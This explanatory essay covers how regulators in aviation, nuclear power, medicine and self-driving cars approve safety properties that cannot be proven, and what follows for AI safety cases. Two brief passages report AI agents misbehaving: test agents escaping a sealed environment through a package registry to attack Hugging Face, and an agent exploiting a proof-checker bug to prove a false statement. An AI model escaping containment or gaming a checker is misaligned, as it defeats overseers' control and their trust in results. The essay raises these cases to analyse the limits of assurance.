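# Precedents for Regulating Safety Properties That Cannot Be Proven

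## What does it mean that a safety property cannot be proven?

A safety property is a statement about what a system will not do, such as "this machine will not give the patient an overdose." Regulators approve many systems for which nobody can prove such a statement. Airliners depend on software that no one can test in every situation, nuclear plants run although severe accidents are too rare for anyone to establish their frequency by counting them, and patients take medicines before anyone knows all the side effects. In each field, the regulator accepts assurance instead of proof. Assurance is evidence and argument that justify confidence in a safety property.

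Developers of artificial intelligence now face the same problem. In September 2026, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* called for structured safety documentation before any further large-scale reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) of the most capable models. The company used aviation and nuclear power as its standard of rigour and acknowledged that matching them would be hard.

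### Proof, measurement and judgement

A regulator who doubts that a system is safe can ask for a mathematical proof, a measured failure rate, or a justified judgement. These rest on different kinds of evidence, although people often talk as if they were grades of the same thing. A system can have strong evidence of one kind and none of another.

Proof is the strongest and narrowest form of assurance. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) describes how the company's language model Claude proved security properties of the compiled code of 123 open-source software libraries. The proofs cover 239 entry points, the places where a test program feeds data into a library, and establish that the program will finish without a crash or a memory error. No tester could try every possible input. *Safety Is $\Pi_1$, Provability Is $\Sigma_1$* (Kang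 and Kim, 2026) describes the usual solution, which is to find an invariant: a condition that holds when the program starts, that no single step of the program can break, and that rules out the violation. Checking these three facts covers every run of the program without tracing any of them. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026), Claude's proofs hold only for inputs under 64 megabytes on a modelled Linux machine with a RISC-V processor.

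A measured failure rate comes from running the system and counting failures. *A Direct Path to Dependable Software* (Jackson, 2009) calculates that a tester needs about 5,000 test cases without a failure to claim with 99% confidence that a program fails on no more than one input in a thousand. A program that failed once in a thousand inputs would have less than a 1% chance of passing that many independent tests. If testing finds ten bugs, the tester needs closer to 20,000 further runs without a failure after fixing them. The resulting estimate has a stated uncertainty and applies only to inputs that resemble the tests. This method becomes impractical at the much lower failure rates required in aviation.

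Most of the time, neither of these settles the matter, and people have to rely on justified judgement. The National Research Council's *Software for Dependable Systems* (2007) illustrates this with a radiation device. The agreed goal is that the device must not harm people. The developers turn this into a specific claim, that the beam will never exceed a certain intensity, and support it with a mechanical interlock and extensive tests of that interlock. Somebody then has to decide whether the interlock is good enough, and whether a patient could be harmed in some way unrelated to beam intensity. A competent reviewer cannot calculate the answer to either question, but can still judge it well or badly.

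A safety case records such a judgement as a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. The evidence can include both proofs and measured rates. Some engineers call much the same document an "assurance case" or "dependability case". The idea owes a good deal to the nuclear industry. *Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Cases* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2024) traces part of it to work on the software that would shut down the British reactor Sizewell B in an emergency.

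The standard a safety case has to meet is partly a matter of taste. The National Research Council wanted reviewing a case to cost at most a tenth of what it costs to build one, so that outsiders could realistically check it. Bloomfield and Rushby set a harder test. Some doubts may remain, but the developers must have found and weighed every credible one and be confident that none of those left would change the decision.

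### What a proof leaves open

Better mathematics will not replace judgement, because a proof about software shows only that a program meets a formal specification, a precise statement of required behaviour that a machine can check. The computer scientist Cliff Jones, whom Bloomfield and Rushby quote, held that whether the specification does anything useful is "not susceptible to mathematical argument."

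The National Research Council explains the gap by separating requirements from specifications. A requirement concerns the world, such as that cars do not collide at a junction. A specification concerns the signals entering and leaving the software, such as that the controller never sends green to two crossing roads at once. To get from the specification to the requirement, an engineer has to assume that the lamps obey the controller and that drivers stop at red. A machine can in principle check that the program meets its specification, but people who know about lamps and drivers have to check those assumptions.

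An accident at Warsaw airport in September 1993 shows what happens when an assumption of this kind fails. An Airbus A320 landed fast, in heavy wind, on a wet runway. To stop pilots from engaging reverse thrust in the air, its designers had written software that allowed it only when both main landing gear legs were compressed. According to the official report, in a transcription at the University of Bielefeld, the right gear touched down 770 metres past the start of the runway and the left gear nine seconds later, at 1,525 metres. Until then, the automatic systems kept the reversers and the ground spoilers (panels that help hold a landing aircraft down) locked. The aircraft ran off the end of the runway and hit an embankment, and one of the pilots died.

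The software did what its specification required, and a proof of its correctness would have succeeded. The specification wrongly assumed that an aircraft without weight on both legs must be flying. Jackson gives the condition as the turning of the wheels, in an account Jackson labels as simplified, while the official report gives it as strut compression. The investigators put the main blame on the crew for not abandoning the landing, so the case is better evidence that a correct program can be unsafe than that the software alone caused the crash.

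The same gap appeared in July 2026, when AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke out of a sealed environment and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. They escaped through the package registry, a component meant for fetching software. Kang and Kim point out that the people who tested the environment had treated this as the registry's only function, although an intruder could make the real registry send requests of its own. A proof that no agent could escape the environment as the testers modelled it would have been valid but would not have prevented the escape.

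Proof checkers can have bugs too. Kang and Kim note that releases in 2026 of Lean, a widely used checker, fixed several flaws, one of which an AI agent had exploited to prove a false statement. In practice, checker bugs are a smaller worry than mismatches between the model and the deployed system, because many projects share one checker and benefit from the same fix, while each new system must be checked against its own model.

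The theory of computation also shows that no general procedure can correctly determine, for every program, whether it will ever behave in a given way. Pérez-Acle (2026), in *No finite rulebook can certify every safe program*, describes a program that searches for an even number above two that is not the sum of two primes, and does something forbidden only if it finds one. To clear that program, a checker would have to prove Goldbach's conjecture, an open problem in mathematics. Engineers can still prove particular programs safe, especially those designed with the proof in mind.

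### Learned systems and general-purpose models

A learned system gets its behaviour from training on data rather than from rules written by engineers. The engineers choose the data and write the training program, which adjusts a very large collection of numbers that determine how the system responds. If it responds badly, an inspector usually cannot point to a line of code as the mistake. A general-purpose model is a learned system, such as a large language model, that a developer sells without limiting it to one task. One customer might use it to summarise contracts, while another lets it run commands on a server.

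The main obstacle here is defining the property to be proven, more than the limit on universal checkers. A model runs as an ordinary program, and some statements about it are exact. "The output never contains this password" is one, because a simple search of the output would reveal any violation. "The model never gives real help to a poisoner" is not exact, because the same explanation of how a toxin affects the nerves can serve a nursing student or a murderer, and the difference lies in what the reader does after the text has left the machine. To prove this property, someone would first have to define "real help" so that a program could recognise it in any conversation on any subject. Nobody yet knows how to do this, and "safe" covers many such properties. The Airbus engineers had a formula for "on the ground" that was wrong in one situation, but for a general-purpose model there is no agreed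 formula for "safe" that anyone could test.

Safety engineers normally narrow a problem before they try to solve it. *Safety Cases Have an Agent Foundations Problem* (Long, 2026) describes the usual steps. Engineers draw a boundary around the system to define what they are responsible for. They state an operating domain, the range of conditions in which the system is meant to work, and gather evidence for those conditions. They usually consider harm from intended use but not from deliberate abuse. In an example from the National Research Council, a collision-avoidance system may be dependable for two aircraft approaching each other below the speed of sound, but undependable at twice that speed or with a third aircraft nearby. The developer can document those limits, and an airline can operate within them.

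A product that accepts any text from anyone has no obvious equivalent. Deliberate abuse is one of regulators' main concerns, so excluding it would defeat the purpose. A developer could restrict the model to a narrow use and assure its safety there, which may well be sensible in a hospital or a cockpit, but this would provide little evidence about the safety of the model as sold.

Proof is possible for some things around a model. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) lists AI-written code, the software that surrounds a model, and the measures that contain it. It concluded that existing methods could not support strong assurance about the behaviour of the most capable systems, though some researchers propose designing AI systems so that proof becomes possible. Claude's 2026 proofs fit this division, since they concern software libraries, not Claude's behaviour.

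Judgement is also harder to justify for large language models. Bloomfield and Rushby hold that justified confidence in a system requires near-complete understanding of how it works, what its hazards are and how its designers have dealt with them. They were writing about conventional computer systems such as flight controls, and no one understands a large language model that well. Westover (2026) argues in *Safety-case-based pacing is not the right way to pace right now* that nobody knows, even in theory, how to make a compelling case that a model capable enough to be dangerous is safe, so requiring one would mostly lead to rubber-stamping. OpenAI is more hopeful and treats full safety cases as something to build towards. The two disagree about whether it helps to start now with imperfect cases, but neither thinks developers can already write one to the standard expected for an aircraft or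 a reactor.

### Three fields that approve without proof

Aviation authorities, chiefly the Federal Aviation Administration in the United States and the European Union Aviation Safety Agency, approve software as part of the aircraft or equipment that carries it. Their rules require failures that would prevent safe flight and landing to be so unlikely that nobody expects one in the whole service life of an aircraft type. Bloomfield and Rushby translate this into roughly one critical failure in a billion hours. No test programme could measure so low a rate, so the authorities rely on development assurance, which is confidence drawn from how engineers specified, built and checked the software. They demand more of this work when a failure would have more serious consequences. The National Research Council objected that a company can follow every prescribed step and still have no direct evidence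 that the finished product is safe.

Nuclear regulators, such as the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, license individual power plants. Serious accidents are too rare to give a useful measured rate, so analysts calculate one. In a probabilistic risk assessment, they list the sequences of events that could lead to an accident and use the failure rates of pumps, valves and operators to work out how often each should occur. One result is the core damage frequency, the calculated number of accidents per reactor-year that seriously damage the nuclear fuel. Regulators also require defence in depth, which means several successive safeguards, even where the calculation suggests that fewer would do.

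Drug agencies approve a medicine for a stated use when they judge that its benefits outweigh its harms. In the United States the Food and Drug Administration decides; in the European Union the European Commission decides on the advice of the European Medicines Agency. Chemists know the structure of the molecule, but nobody can derive from it what the drug will do in a human body, so the agencies rely on pivotal trials, controlled trials in which researchers typically assign patients at random to the drug or to a comparison treatment. A trial with a few thousand patients will probably miss a harm that affects one in fifty thousand. To detect such harms, the agencies depend on post-market surveillance, the collection of evidence about harm once the product is in use. They can add warnings to a medicine or take it off the market if that evidence is unfavourable.

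## How much can testing alone show?

Software tests can miss a rare fault if there are too few runs, just as a drug trial can miss a rare side effect if there are too few patients. How much a clean record rules out depends on the number of trials, not the complexity of the system, so the same simple calculation applies to pills, cars and flight controls.

### The rule of three

Suppose a system fails with the same small probability $p$ on every trial, and no trial influences another. The chance of getting through one trial is $1-p$, and the chance of getting through $n$ in a row is $(1-p)^n$. A tester who has seen $n$ trials and no failure wants to know how large $p$ could still be. If $p$ were large, a clean run would have taken a great deal of luck. So the tester decides how much luck is too much to believe in, usually a chance of 5%, and solves

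$$(1-p)^n = 0.05$$

Taking logarithms gives $n\ln(1-p) = \ln 0.05 \approx -3$. For small $p$, $\ln(1-p)$ is almost exactly $-p$, which leaves

$$p \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

By the rule of three, if a system completes $n$ trials without a failure, the 95% upper confidence bound on its failure rate is about $3/n$. This bound is the highest failure rate still compatible with the test results. After 300 trials without a failure, the tester can claim at that confidence level that the failure rate is at most 1 in 100, and after 3,000, at most 1 in 1,000.

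A tester who wants 99% confidence replaces the 3 with 4.6, because $\ln 0.01 \approx -4.6$. That is roughly how Jackson arrived at 5,000 tests for a failure rate of one in a thousand. For a system that runs continuously, hours replace trials. *Practical Statistical Evaluation of Critical Software* (Ladkin and Littlewood, 2015) tabulates both cases. To claim less than one failure in 100,000 hours, an engineer needs 300,000 hours without a failure at 95% confidence or 460,000 at 99%. A single failure raises the 95% bound to about $4.7/n$, so the test has to run more than 50% longer to support the same claim.

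The 95% means that a system worse than the bound would have passed the test less than one time in twenty. It is not the probability that this system is good enough, which also depends on what people had reason to believe before the test.

### One failure in a billion hours

Showing by testing alone that a system meets aviation's target of about one critical failure in a billion hours would take three billion failure-free hours. One aircraft flying day and night would need about 340,000 years to accumulate them, and a thousand aircraft would need 340 years. Even so, the target is reasonable. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, cite an estimate that a fleet of 1,000 aircraft meeting it would still have about a one in ten chance of such a failure over 30 years, and each aircraft carries many critical systems.

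In the same year, NASA researchers Butler and Finelli calculated how long laboratory testing would take in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*. They set the target at one failure in a billion ten-hour flights. A system that just meets this target fails on average once in ten billion hours, which is ten times stricter than one failure in a billion hours.

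| Copies on test | Expected time to the first failure |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1,141,550 years |
| 10 | 114,155 years |
| 100 | 11,415 years |
| 10,000 | 114 years |

Even these times are too short, because one failure is poor evidence. Suppose the testers stop at the first failure and set the pass mark so that a system exactly on target fails the test only one time in twenty. A system ten times worse than the target would then pass more than half the time. To keep that risk reasonably low, the testers would have to wait for about three failures, which would take 342 years with 10,000 copies. Butler and Finelli added that testers of such expensive equipment can rarely afford more than ten copies.

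### Why debugging records do not shorten the wait

Engineers usually test a program until it fails, fix the bug and test again, and the time between failures tends to grow. A reliability growth model extrapolates from those times to the failure rate of the latest version. If such a model were trustworthy at very low failure rates, engineers could use it in place of centuries of testing.

Butler and Finelli tried this on data from an earlier experiment with six programs. One program failed on 98% of inputs after its first bug was fixed and on 0.08% after its sixth, and the logarithms of the failure rates fell roughly along a straight line. To meet the target, a flight-control program that handles ten inputs a second can fail on no more than about $2.8 \times 10^{-15}$ of them. On the fitted line, this program would reach that rate after 23 bugs are fixed. But the 23rd bug would cause a failure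 only about once in $10^{14}$ inputs, so testers working in real time would need around 340,000 years to find that bug alone. For the other programs, finding the last bug would take from 45,000 to 680,000 years. These estimates assume that the straight line still holds at failure rates nobody has observed.

Testing has diminishing returns, Littlewood and Strigini explain, because the bugs that cause frequent failures turn up first. The remaining bugs cause failures less often, so each takes longer to find, and removing it improves the program less. In one military-style command and control system, testing time grew nearly twelvefold between the 40th failure and the 130th, while the estimated mean time to the next failure grew less than fourfold. In data from some large systems, about a third of the faults caused errors only once in 5,000 years of running.

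A fix can also introduce a new fault that is worse than the old one. Most growth models assume perfect repairs or average out the bad ones, which may be adequate for office software. For a safety-critical program, the only evidence from testing that a fix did no harm is another long run without failure, and the rule of three applies to that run too.

### What a clean record predicts

Littlewood and Strigini preferred to ask a more direct question: given a clean record, how likely is the system to keep working? They answered it with Bayesian statistics, in which an observer starts with some belief about the failure rate and updates it on the evidence. Take an observer with no prior belief, who treats every failure rate as equally plausible. After $t_0$ hours without failure, high rates have become less plausible, in proportion to $e^{-\lambda t_0}$ for a rate $\lambda$. Averaging the chance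 of survival over all the rates gives

$$P(\text{no failure in the next } t \text{ hours}) = \frac{t_0}{t_0 + t}$$

When $t$ equals $t_0$, the probability is one half. After 1,000 clean hours, this observer should be 99% confident that the next ten hours will be clean and 50% confident about the next 1,000, and should put the chance of a billion more clean hours at about one in a million.

Engineers who test an aircraft are not so ignorant. They know who wrote the program, how carefully, and how similar programs have fared. Littlewood and Strigini's method allows for such knowledge. But to conclude after 1,000 hours of testing that a system will more likely than not survive a million, an observer has to have more or less believed that before the test began. Anyone who claims a very low failure rate therefore has to justify that prior belief, because a feasible test will barely change it.

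One candidate is the track record of the development method. Suppose a company has used the same method for $n$ products and every one met its reliability target. If the projects are independent and equally likely to succeed, and the observer again starts from ignorance, the expected chance that the next product will succeed is

$$\frac{n+1}{n+2}$$

After ten successes out of ten, the probability that the eleventh product also succeeds is 11/12, or about 92%. Reaching 99% takes 98 successes in a row, and few companies have built 98 flight-control systems.

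The formula starts from complete ignorance, which may undervalue a development method with a good engineering rationale. But two of its other assumptions favor the method. It assumes that somebody knows whether each earlier product succeeded, when success means a failure rate that only long service in a large fleet could reveal. It also assumes that the new project is similar to the old ones, and engineers have no agreed measure of similarity. Littlewood and Strigini asked whether building an automatic landing system is similar to building a fly-by-wire system (one that passes the pilot's commands through a computer), and if so, how similar. Aviation authorities rely on development methods, so they have to accept this uncertainty.

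The evidence still had not improved much when Littlewood and Strigini (2011) looked back over two decades in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*. They complained that nobody was systematically collecting figures on how well the recommended practices worked, such as how often a property that engineers had "proved" turned out to be false.

### What the arithmetic takes for granted

All these formulas assume that the test inputs resemble the inputs in real use. Ladkin and Littlewood go further and insist that the two distributions be identical. In their example, a particular combination of inputs switches a program into maintenance mode, where it stops doing its critical job. The supplier's records don't include such episodes because nobody counts maintenance as normal operation. If a new customer's equipment occasionally produces that combination by chance, the program will occasionally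 fail, even though the customer's inputs otherwise match the supplier's.

A literal demand for identical inputs would rule out nearly every use of the method, including the ones that work. A tester can tolerate differences that don't affect failure, but identifying them takes knowledge of the program's internals, and much of the appeal of testing was that it didn't require such knowledge. Developers can also be wrong about what counts as an input. In another of Ladkin and Littlewood's cases, a developer assured the assessors that a program did not use satellite navigation signals, but the program soon stopped working properly after the assessors switched on a jammer. The same arithmetic applies to AI models, whose users can type in anything.

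The system also has to stay the same. Hours logged on one version count towards the next only if there is good reason to think the change did no harm, and a cautious tester restarts the count at zero. Even an unaltered program can differ from one run to the next. Ladkin and Littlewood mention that Linux deliberately leaves part of its memory uncleared at start-up, as a source of random numbers, so something carries over from each run to the next and the runs are not strictly independent trials.

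Finally, somebody has to notice the failures, and this condition matters more now that computing is cheaper. A data centre running 340,000 copies of a flight program would log three billion hours in a year, which was out of the question in 1993 and is now possible, though expensive. Littlewood and Strigini pointed out in 2011 that fast simulation only moves the doubt to the test equipment and to whatever decides whether an output is correct. If a simulator's builders had shared the Airbus designers' assumption about compressed landing gear, it would have scored the locked reversers in the Warsaw landing as correct behaviour, however many hours it ran.

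### Why separately written programs fail together

Engineers have long protected hardware by duplicating it. If two pumps fail independently, each once in a thousand demands, both fail together once in a million. The same approach looks attractive for software. Several teams each write a program from one specification, the versions run side by side, and a voting mechanism selects the majority answer.

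If the versions failed independently, the gain would be very large. Butler and Finelli take three versions that each fail on one input in a million. Two or more would then fail together on about three inputs in a trillion, which at one input a second is about one system failure in 100 million hours. Testers could establish the one-in-a-million rate for each version by running three million inputs without a failure, which would take five weeks. This saving in testing time depends on independence, because without it the same three versions could produce a system that fails about once in a hundred hours, or one that never fails.

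In 1986, John Knight and Nancy Leveson tested the assumption that separately written versions of a program fail independently. They obtained 27 versions of one program and ran them on a million inputs. The versions were good, failing on average on seven in 10,000 inputs, but they failed together far more often than they would have if their failures were independent. Knight and Leveson rejected independence at 99% confidence. Critics disputed the experiment's credibility, but other researchers then repeated the finding.

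It is easy to see how teams with the same training could make the same mistake. Littlewood and Strigini describe a less obvious cause, which operates even when the teams share nothing: some inputs are harder than others. Suppose that 1% of inputs are hard, that each version fails on a tenth of those, and that no version ever fails on the rest. Each version then fails on one input in a thousand, and independence predicts that two will fail together on one in a million. But both fail on a hundredth of the hard inputs, which is one input in 10,000 overall, a hundred times the prediction. In general, if $\theta$ is the chance that a version fails on a given input, the chance that two versions both fail is

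$$E[\theta^2] = E[\theta]^2 + \mathrm{Var}(\theta)$$

The first term is the prediction under independence. The second term, the variance of $\theta$, measures how much difficulty varies from input to input, and is zero only if every input is equally hard.

Separate versions still help, since voted systems were more reliable than single versions in the experiments. But engineers cannot assume the size of the gain, or measure it at the level aviation needs. Butler and Finelli imagine versions that each fail once in 100,000 hours. If the versions failed independently, they would fail together about once in ten billion hours. If they actually failed together once in ten million hours, a century of testing would most likely show no joint failure, and the testers would conclude that the versions were independent when the system failed about a thousand times as often as they believed. Experiments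 of feasible length can expose strong dependence but can never establish that dependence is weak enough.

### Where counting works: driverless cars

The limit on what testing can show depends on the claim, the level of confidence required and how much testing someone can pay for. Littlewood and Strigini reject the fixed numerical limit that other writers have attributed to them, often one failure in 10,000 or 100,000 demands. A system that acts rarely is much easier to test than a flight-control program, because testers can skip the idle time. Butler and Finelli calculate that a program that handles one input a day, with each input taking a tenth of a second to test, would need 1.3 years of testing, while the flight-control program would need over a million years.

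Driverless cars are a good case for counting failures because human drivers set a fairly low standard. In 2013, Americans suffered 1.09 road deaths per 100 million miles. At 25 miles an hour, that is one death in about 3.7 million hours, or about 270 times aviation's target rate for critical failures. *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 paper by Kalra and Paddock of the RAND Corporation, a policy research institute, calculated how far driverless cars would have to drive to demonstrate their safety relative to human drivers.

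| Claim about the driverless car | Miles needed for deaths | Miles needed for reported injuries |
|---|---|---|
| Rate no higher than for humans, if no failure occurs (95% confidence) | 275 million | 3.9 million |
| Rate known to within 20% (95% confidence) | 8.8 billion | 125 million |
| Rate 20% lower than for humans (95% confidence, with an 80% chance of detecting the difference) | 11 billion | 161 million |

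The first row applies the rule of three again, dividing 3 by 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles to get 275 million miles. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would take 12.5 years to cover that distance and about 400 years to cover 8.8 billion miles. At the time, Google's driverless fleet had covered 1.3 million miles. Kalra and Paddock concluded that developers "cannot drive their way to safety" and would need other kinds of evidence.

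Their arithmetic was right, but the fleet grew. In a thread titled *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a contributor to a system-safety mailing list asked why anyone should assume only 100 vehicles. A fleet of 100,000, each driving one hour a day for 250 days a year, would cover 8.8 billion miles in 14 years. But a fleet of that size is no longer a test fleet, because the public is already riding in it and crossing the road in front of it.

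Google's project became the company Waymo, whose cars had driven 170.7 million miles without a human driver by the end of 2025 and 271.3 million by the end of June 2026, across Phoenix, the San Francisco Bay Area, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta. Waymo reports 0.01 crashes with a serious injury or death per million miles, 95% fewer than the 0.21 for human drivers in the same areas. That is about three such crashes where human drivers would have had about 58. Crashes with any reported injury were 82% less frequent. Waymo made these comparisons itself, but it publishes the data behind them. TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026) describes an independent study that also found fewer crashes, though by a smaller margin. Over roughly 50 million miles, Waymo's cars had 1.28 crashes per million miles, against 4.06 for human drivers.

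Counting detected Waymo's improvement sooner than the RAND table might suggest, partly because the improvement was so large. The longest distances in that table are for a car only 20% better than a human driver. Under Kalra and Paddock's formula, a car that halves the human rate needs about a tenth of that mileage, and Waymo reduced the rate by more than half.

Waymo acknowledges that it has not driven far enough for a statistically significant result on deaths, and it counts them together with serious injuries. At the national rate that RAND used, human drivers would have had about three deaths over 271 million miles, so even a record with no deaths would be right at the edge of 95% confidence.

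The usual assumptions hold fairly well for this record. Injuries are easy to recognise, but drivers fail to report about a third of injury crashes to the police, so Waymo raises the human injury figure to account for an estimate of unreported crashes. It also weights the human crash rates towards the parts of each city where its cars drive most, so that the driving conditions are comparable. The comparison leaves out freeways, and none of the five cities gets much snow. Analysts quoted by Quartz (2026) also point out that the cars keep to urban roads mapped in advance. The results therefore support claims about these cars in similar places, but provide little evidence about how safe they would be on snowy mountain roads.

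The weakest assumption is that the system does not change. Waymo pools the miles from all its software releases because each release alone would have too few. This is common practice in road-safety research and a fair way to judge whether the service as a whole has reduced injuries, but it cannot show that the latest release is as good as earlier ones. A new release has no public miles yet, so Waymo checks it against internal acceptance criteria to decide whether to deploy it, and defends that process with a safety case.

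## How does aviation approve software whose failure rate nobody can measure?

A new flight-control program, like a new Waymo release, has no service record, and no feasible test can replace one. Aviation authorities accept development assurance instead, and they base the amount they require on a study of what could go wrong.

### From a hazard to a software level

Engineers start with the aircraft's systems and ask what would happen if each one stopped working or acted at the wrong time. Each bad outcome they identify is a failure condition, such as the elevator (the tail surface that tilts the nose up or down) moving without a command. The FAA's *AC 25.1309-1B*, a circular that accompanies the agency's *System Safety Assessments* (2024) rule, grades failure conditions by their effect on the aircraft and the people in it, and limits how often each grade may occur. The worst failure condition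 a program could contribute to determines its software level.

The level determines how many objectives the developers must meet. These objectives come from DO-178C, which two standards bodies, RTCA in the United States and EUROCAE in Europe, published in 2011. The authorities accept it as a way of showing that software complies with their rules. Each objective describes a result, such as source code that complies with the requirements, and developers choose how to achieve it. They must meet some objectives "with independence", meaning that someone other than the author checks the work. Brosgol and Comar (2010), in *DO-178C*, give the counts for the previous edition, DO-178B.

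| Worst effect of the failure | Grade | Limit per flight hour, roughly | Software level | Objectives | Of these, with independence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Several deaths, usually with loss of the aircraft | Catastrophic | 1 in a billion | A | 66 | 25 |
| Serious or fatal injury to a few people, or an overwhelmed crew | Hazardous | 1 in 10 million | B | 65 | 14 |
| Much heavier workload, possibly injuries | Major | 1 in 100,000 | C | 57 | 2 |
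| Slightly heavier workload, some discomfort | Minor | 1 in 1,000 | D | 28 | 2 |
| None | No safety effect | No limit | E | 0 | 0 |

DO-178C has slightly more objectives. Holloway's *Making the Implicit Explicit* counts 71 at level A, 69 at B and 63 at C. In both editions, levels A and B have almost the same objectives and differ mainly in how much of the checking must be independent. The number of objectives falls sharply at level D, where developers still test the program against its main requirements, but DO-178B did not require anyone to review the source code.

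### Why software gets no number of its own

The limit of one in a billion applies to a failure condition of the aircraft. To show that a system meets it, engineers estimate how many times the condition would occur over the life of all aircraft of the type, then divide by the total hours those aircraft will fly. They build the estimate from the failure rates of parts. This works reasonably well for a pump, because pumps wear out and airlines record when they do.

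This calculation does not include programming mistakes. The FAA circular distinguishes a failure, in which a part no longer works as intended, from an error, which can be a mistake in the requirements, design or code. Errors can cause failures, but the circular does not count them as failures. An analyst calculating how likely an aircraft's elevator is to move by itself will therefore enter a failure rate for the computer's hardware but none for its program.

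Software does have a failure rate. A faulty program fails whenever the conditions that trigger the fault recur, and how often they recur is a matter of probability. Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues write in *Toward a Formalism for Conservative Claims about the Dependability of Software-Based Systems* that software experts used to dispute this but most now accept it. Nobody can measure the rate at the level aviation needs, however, and under the circular, the applicant may rely on development assurance instead where exhaustive testing is impossible.

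No objective in DO-178C establishes a failure rate for level A software, though people sometimes read the table as if it set a rate of one in a billion hours. Bishop and colleagues call the one-in-a-billion requirement for flight-critical systems "controversial" and ask how confident a regulator should be that software meets it when the developer has followed the guidelines, but they give no figure. In 2006 the computer scientist John Rushby described the position as "Because we cannot demonstrate how well we've done, we'll show how hard we've tried," a remark that Brosgol and Comar quote.

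The authorities require more than the calculation. The FAA rule allows no single failure to cause a catastrophe, however improbable, so designers have to provide a backup even for a part that almost never breaks. Under the circular, meeting the numerical targets counts as evidence for approval but may not be enough.

### Requirements, tracing and tools

Most of the objectives concern a chain of documents. The engineers who design the aircraft's systems assign some requirements to software. The software developers turn these into high-level requirements, which state what the program must do, and then into low-level requirements detailed enough to code from. They then write source code, which a compiler turns into the instructions the computer runs. Somebody has to check at each step that the new version agrees with the one before.

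Developers also have to trace the links in both directions. They show that each requirement has code that implements it and a test that exercises it, and that each piece of code exists because of some requirement. Ordinary software companies often do the first and rarely the second. In an aircraft the second matters as much, because nobody has assessed the hazards of a function that no requirement called for. Developers sometimes find that they need to add a requirement that no one higher up asked for, and they have to send it back to the people who assess the safety of the system.

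Testers likewise derive tests from the requirements, and only afterwards measure how much of the code the tests have exercised. Brosgol and Comar list four reasons why a piece of code might not be exercised. A test or a requirement may be missing. The code may be dead, in which case the developers remove it. Or it may be deliberately switched off in this aircraft, in which case they have to show that it will stay off.

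Software tools also need assurance if developers rely on their output without checking it. A tool that generates code can put errors into the program, so its makers must provide more evidence than the makers of a tool that only looks for errors and can at worst miss one. Without this rule, a company could meet the objectives for the flight software by hand and then leave the last step to a program that nobody had examined.

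### How much coverage is enough

How much of the code the tests must exercise depends on the level. At level C, every statement has to run at least once. At level B, every decision also has to come out both true and false. Level A adds modified condition/decision coverage (MC/DC), which requires the tests to show that each condition inside a decision can change the outcome by itself.

Suppose a cockpit warning should sound if the aircraft is low and its landing gear is up, or if the pilot presses a test button. With A for "low", B for "gear up" and C for "button pressed", the decision is "(A and B) or C". The three conditions can combine in eight ways, but MC/DC requires only four tests.

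| Test | A: low | B: gear up | C: button pressed | Correct result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Yes | Yes | No | Warning |
| 2 | No | Yes | No | Silence |
| 3 | Yes | No | No | Silence |
| 4 | Yes | No | Yes | Warning |

Tests 1 and 2 differ only in altitude and have different results, so altitude can decide the outcome. Tests 1 and 3 show the same for the landing gear, and tests 3 and 4 for the button. A decision with $n$ conditions needs at least $n+1$ tests, while trying every combination would take $2^n$. For ten conditions, that is at least 11 tests instead of 1,024.

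The stricter criterion catches more errors. Test 1 alone would run every statement, and tests 1 and 2 together would make the decision come out both true and false. If the programmer had forgotten the button, the program would still pass tests 1 and 2 but would fail test 4.

Now suppose the programmer misplaced the brackets and wrote "A and (B or C)". The button then works only when the aircraft is low. This faulty program still passes all four tests, and those tests achieve full MC/DC on it. A tester who worked from the requirement would probably think of pressing the button at high altitude, but the coverage measurement would not reveal that this test was missing. MC/DC is a good check on how thorough the tests were, but it falls well short of showing that the logic is right.

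### The argument that nobody wrote down

DO-178C has many objectives and hardly any explanation of why meeting them should make software safe. With FAA funding, NASA researchers Holloway and Graydon (2018) tried to work out the explanation in *Explicate '78*. They rewrote DO-178C as an assurance case, with conclusions, premises and the reasons that connect them. They kept the original wording wherever they could and did not guess at reasons missing from the text.

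The simplest version of the argument, for level D, has two premises. The first is that the high-level requirements correctly refine the requirements that the system designers gave to software, and the second is that the finished program satisfies the high-level requirements. Together they imply that the program is correct, but the argument's conclusion is that the program does its job at an acceptable level of safety.

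Correct software can be unsafe, as the Airbus landing at Warsaw showed. Holloway and Graydon argue that correct software is safe, assuming that a separate safety process has already put everything necessary for safety into the requirements. That process also assigns the software level. If it classifies a catastrophic failure as minor, the developers will follow the rules for level D and be more likely to leave in a critical error. And if the requirements are bad, developers who meet every objective will faithfully implement bad requirements. Holloway and Graydon say that people in aviation understand this well, but they warn that DO-178C alone would poorly serve a field in which programmers usually write their own requirements.

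Much of the document concerns confidence that the software is correct. Holloway provisionally assigned 21 of the 71 level A objectives to the main argument about correctness, 36 to a supporting argument about how far to believe the main one, and 14 to the background. Test coverage is in the supporting argument because a program can be correct even if the tests never ran half of it, but an assessor would have less reason to think so.

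The researchers had most trouble finding the reasons. They found nothing in the text to explain why compliance, accuracy, consistency and traceability are enough to accept the high-level requirements at level D when level C demands more, so they could write only that meeting those objectives is sufficient. Members of the committee that wrote DO-178C generally agreed that nearly all the objectives were needed, but they did not agree on why, and they agreed even less on why an objective belonged to one level and not another.

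Holloway and Graydon still judged the overall argument adequate in the abstract. They thought an assessor could decide whether it holds for a particular program only by looking at that program's documents, which supports the FAA's practice of approving software only as part of a specific product.

### Does it work?

The best evidence for this approach is the accident record. Brosgol and Comar reported in 2010 that no one had died in commercial aviation because of software certified to level A. A few years later, Holloway wrote that he knew of no fatal airliner accident that investigators had attributed to a software error. He added that software had prevented many accidents. Warning systems that compare the aircraft's position with the terrain have almost ended crashes in which a crew flies a working aircraft into the ground, which were once among the most common kinds.

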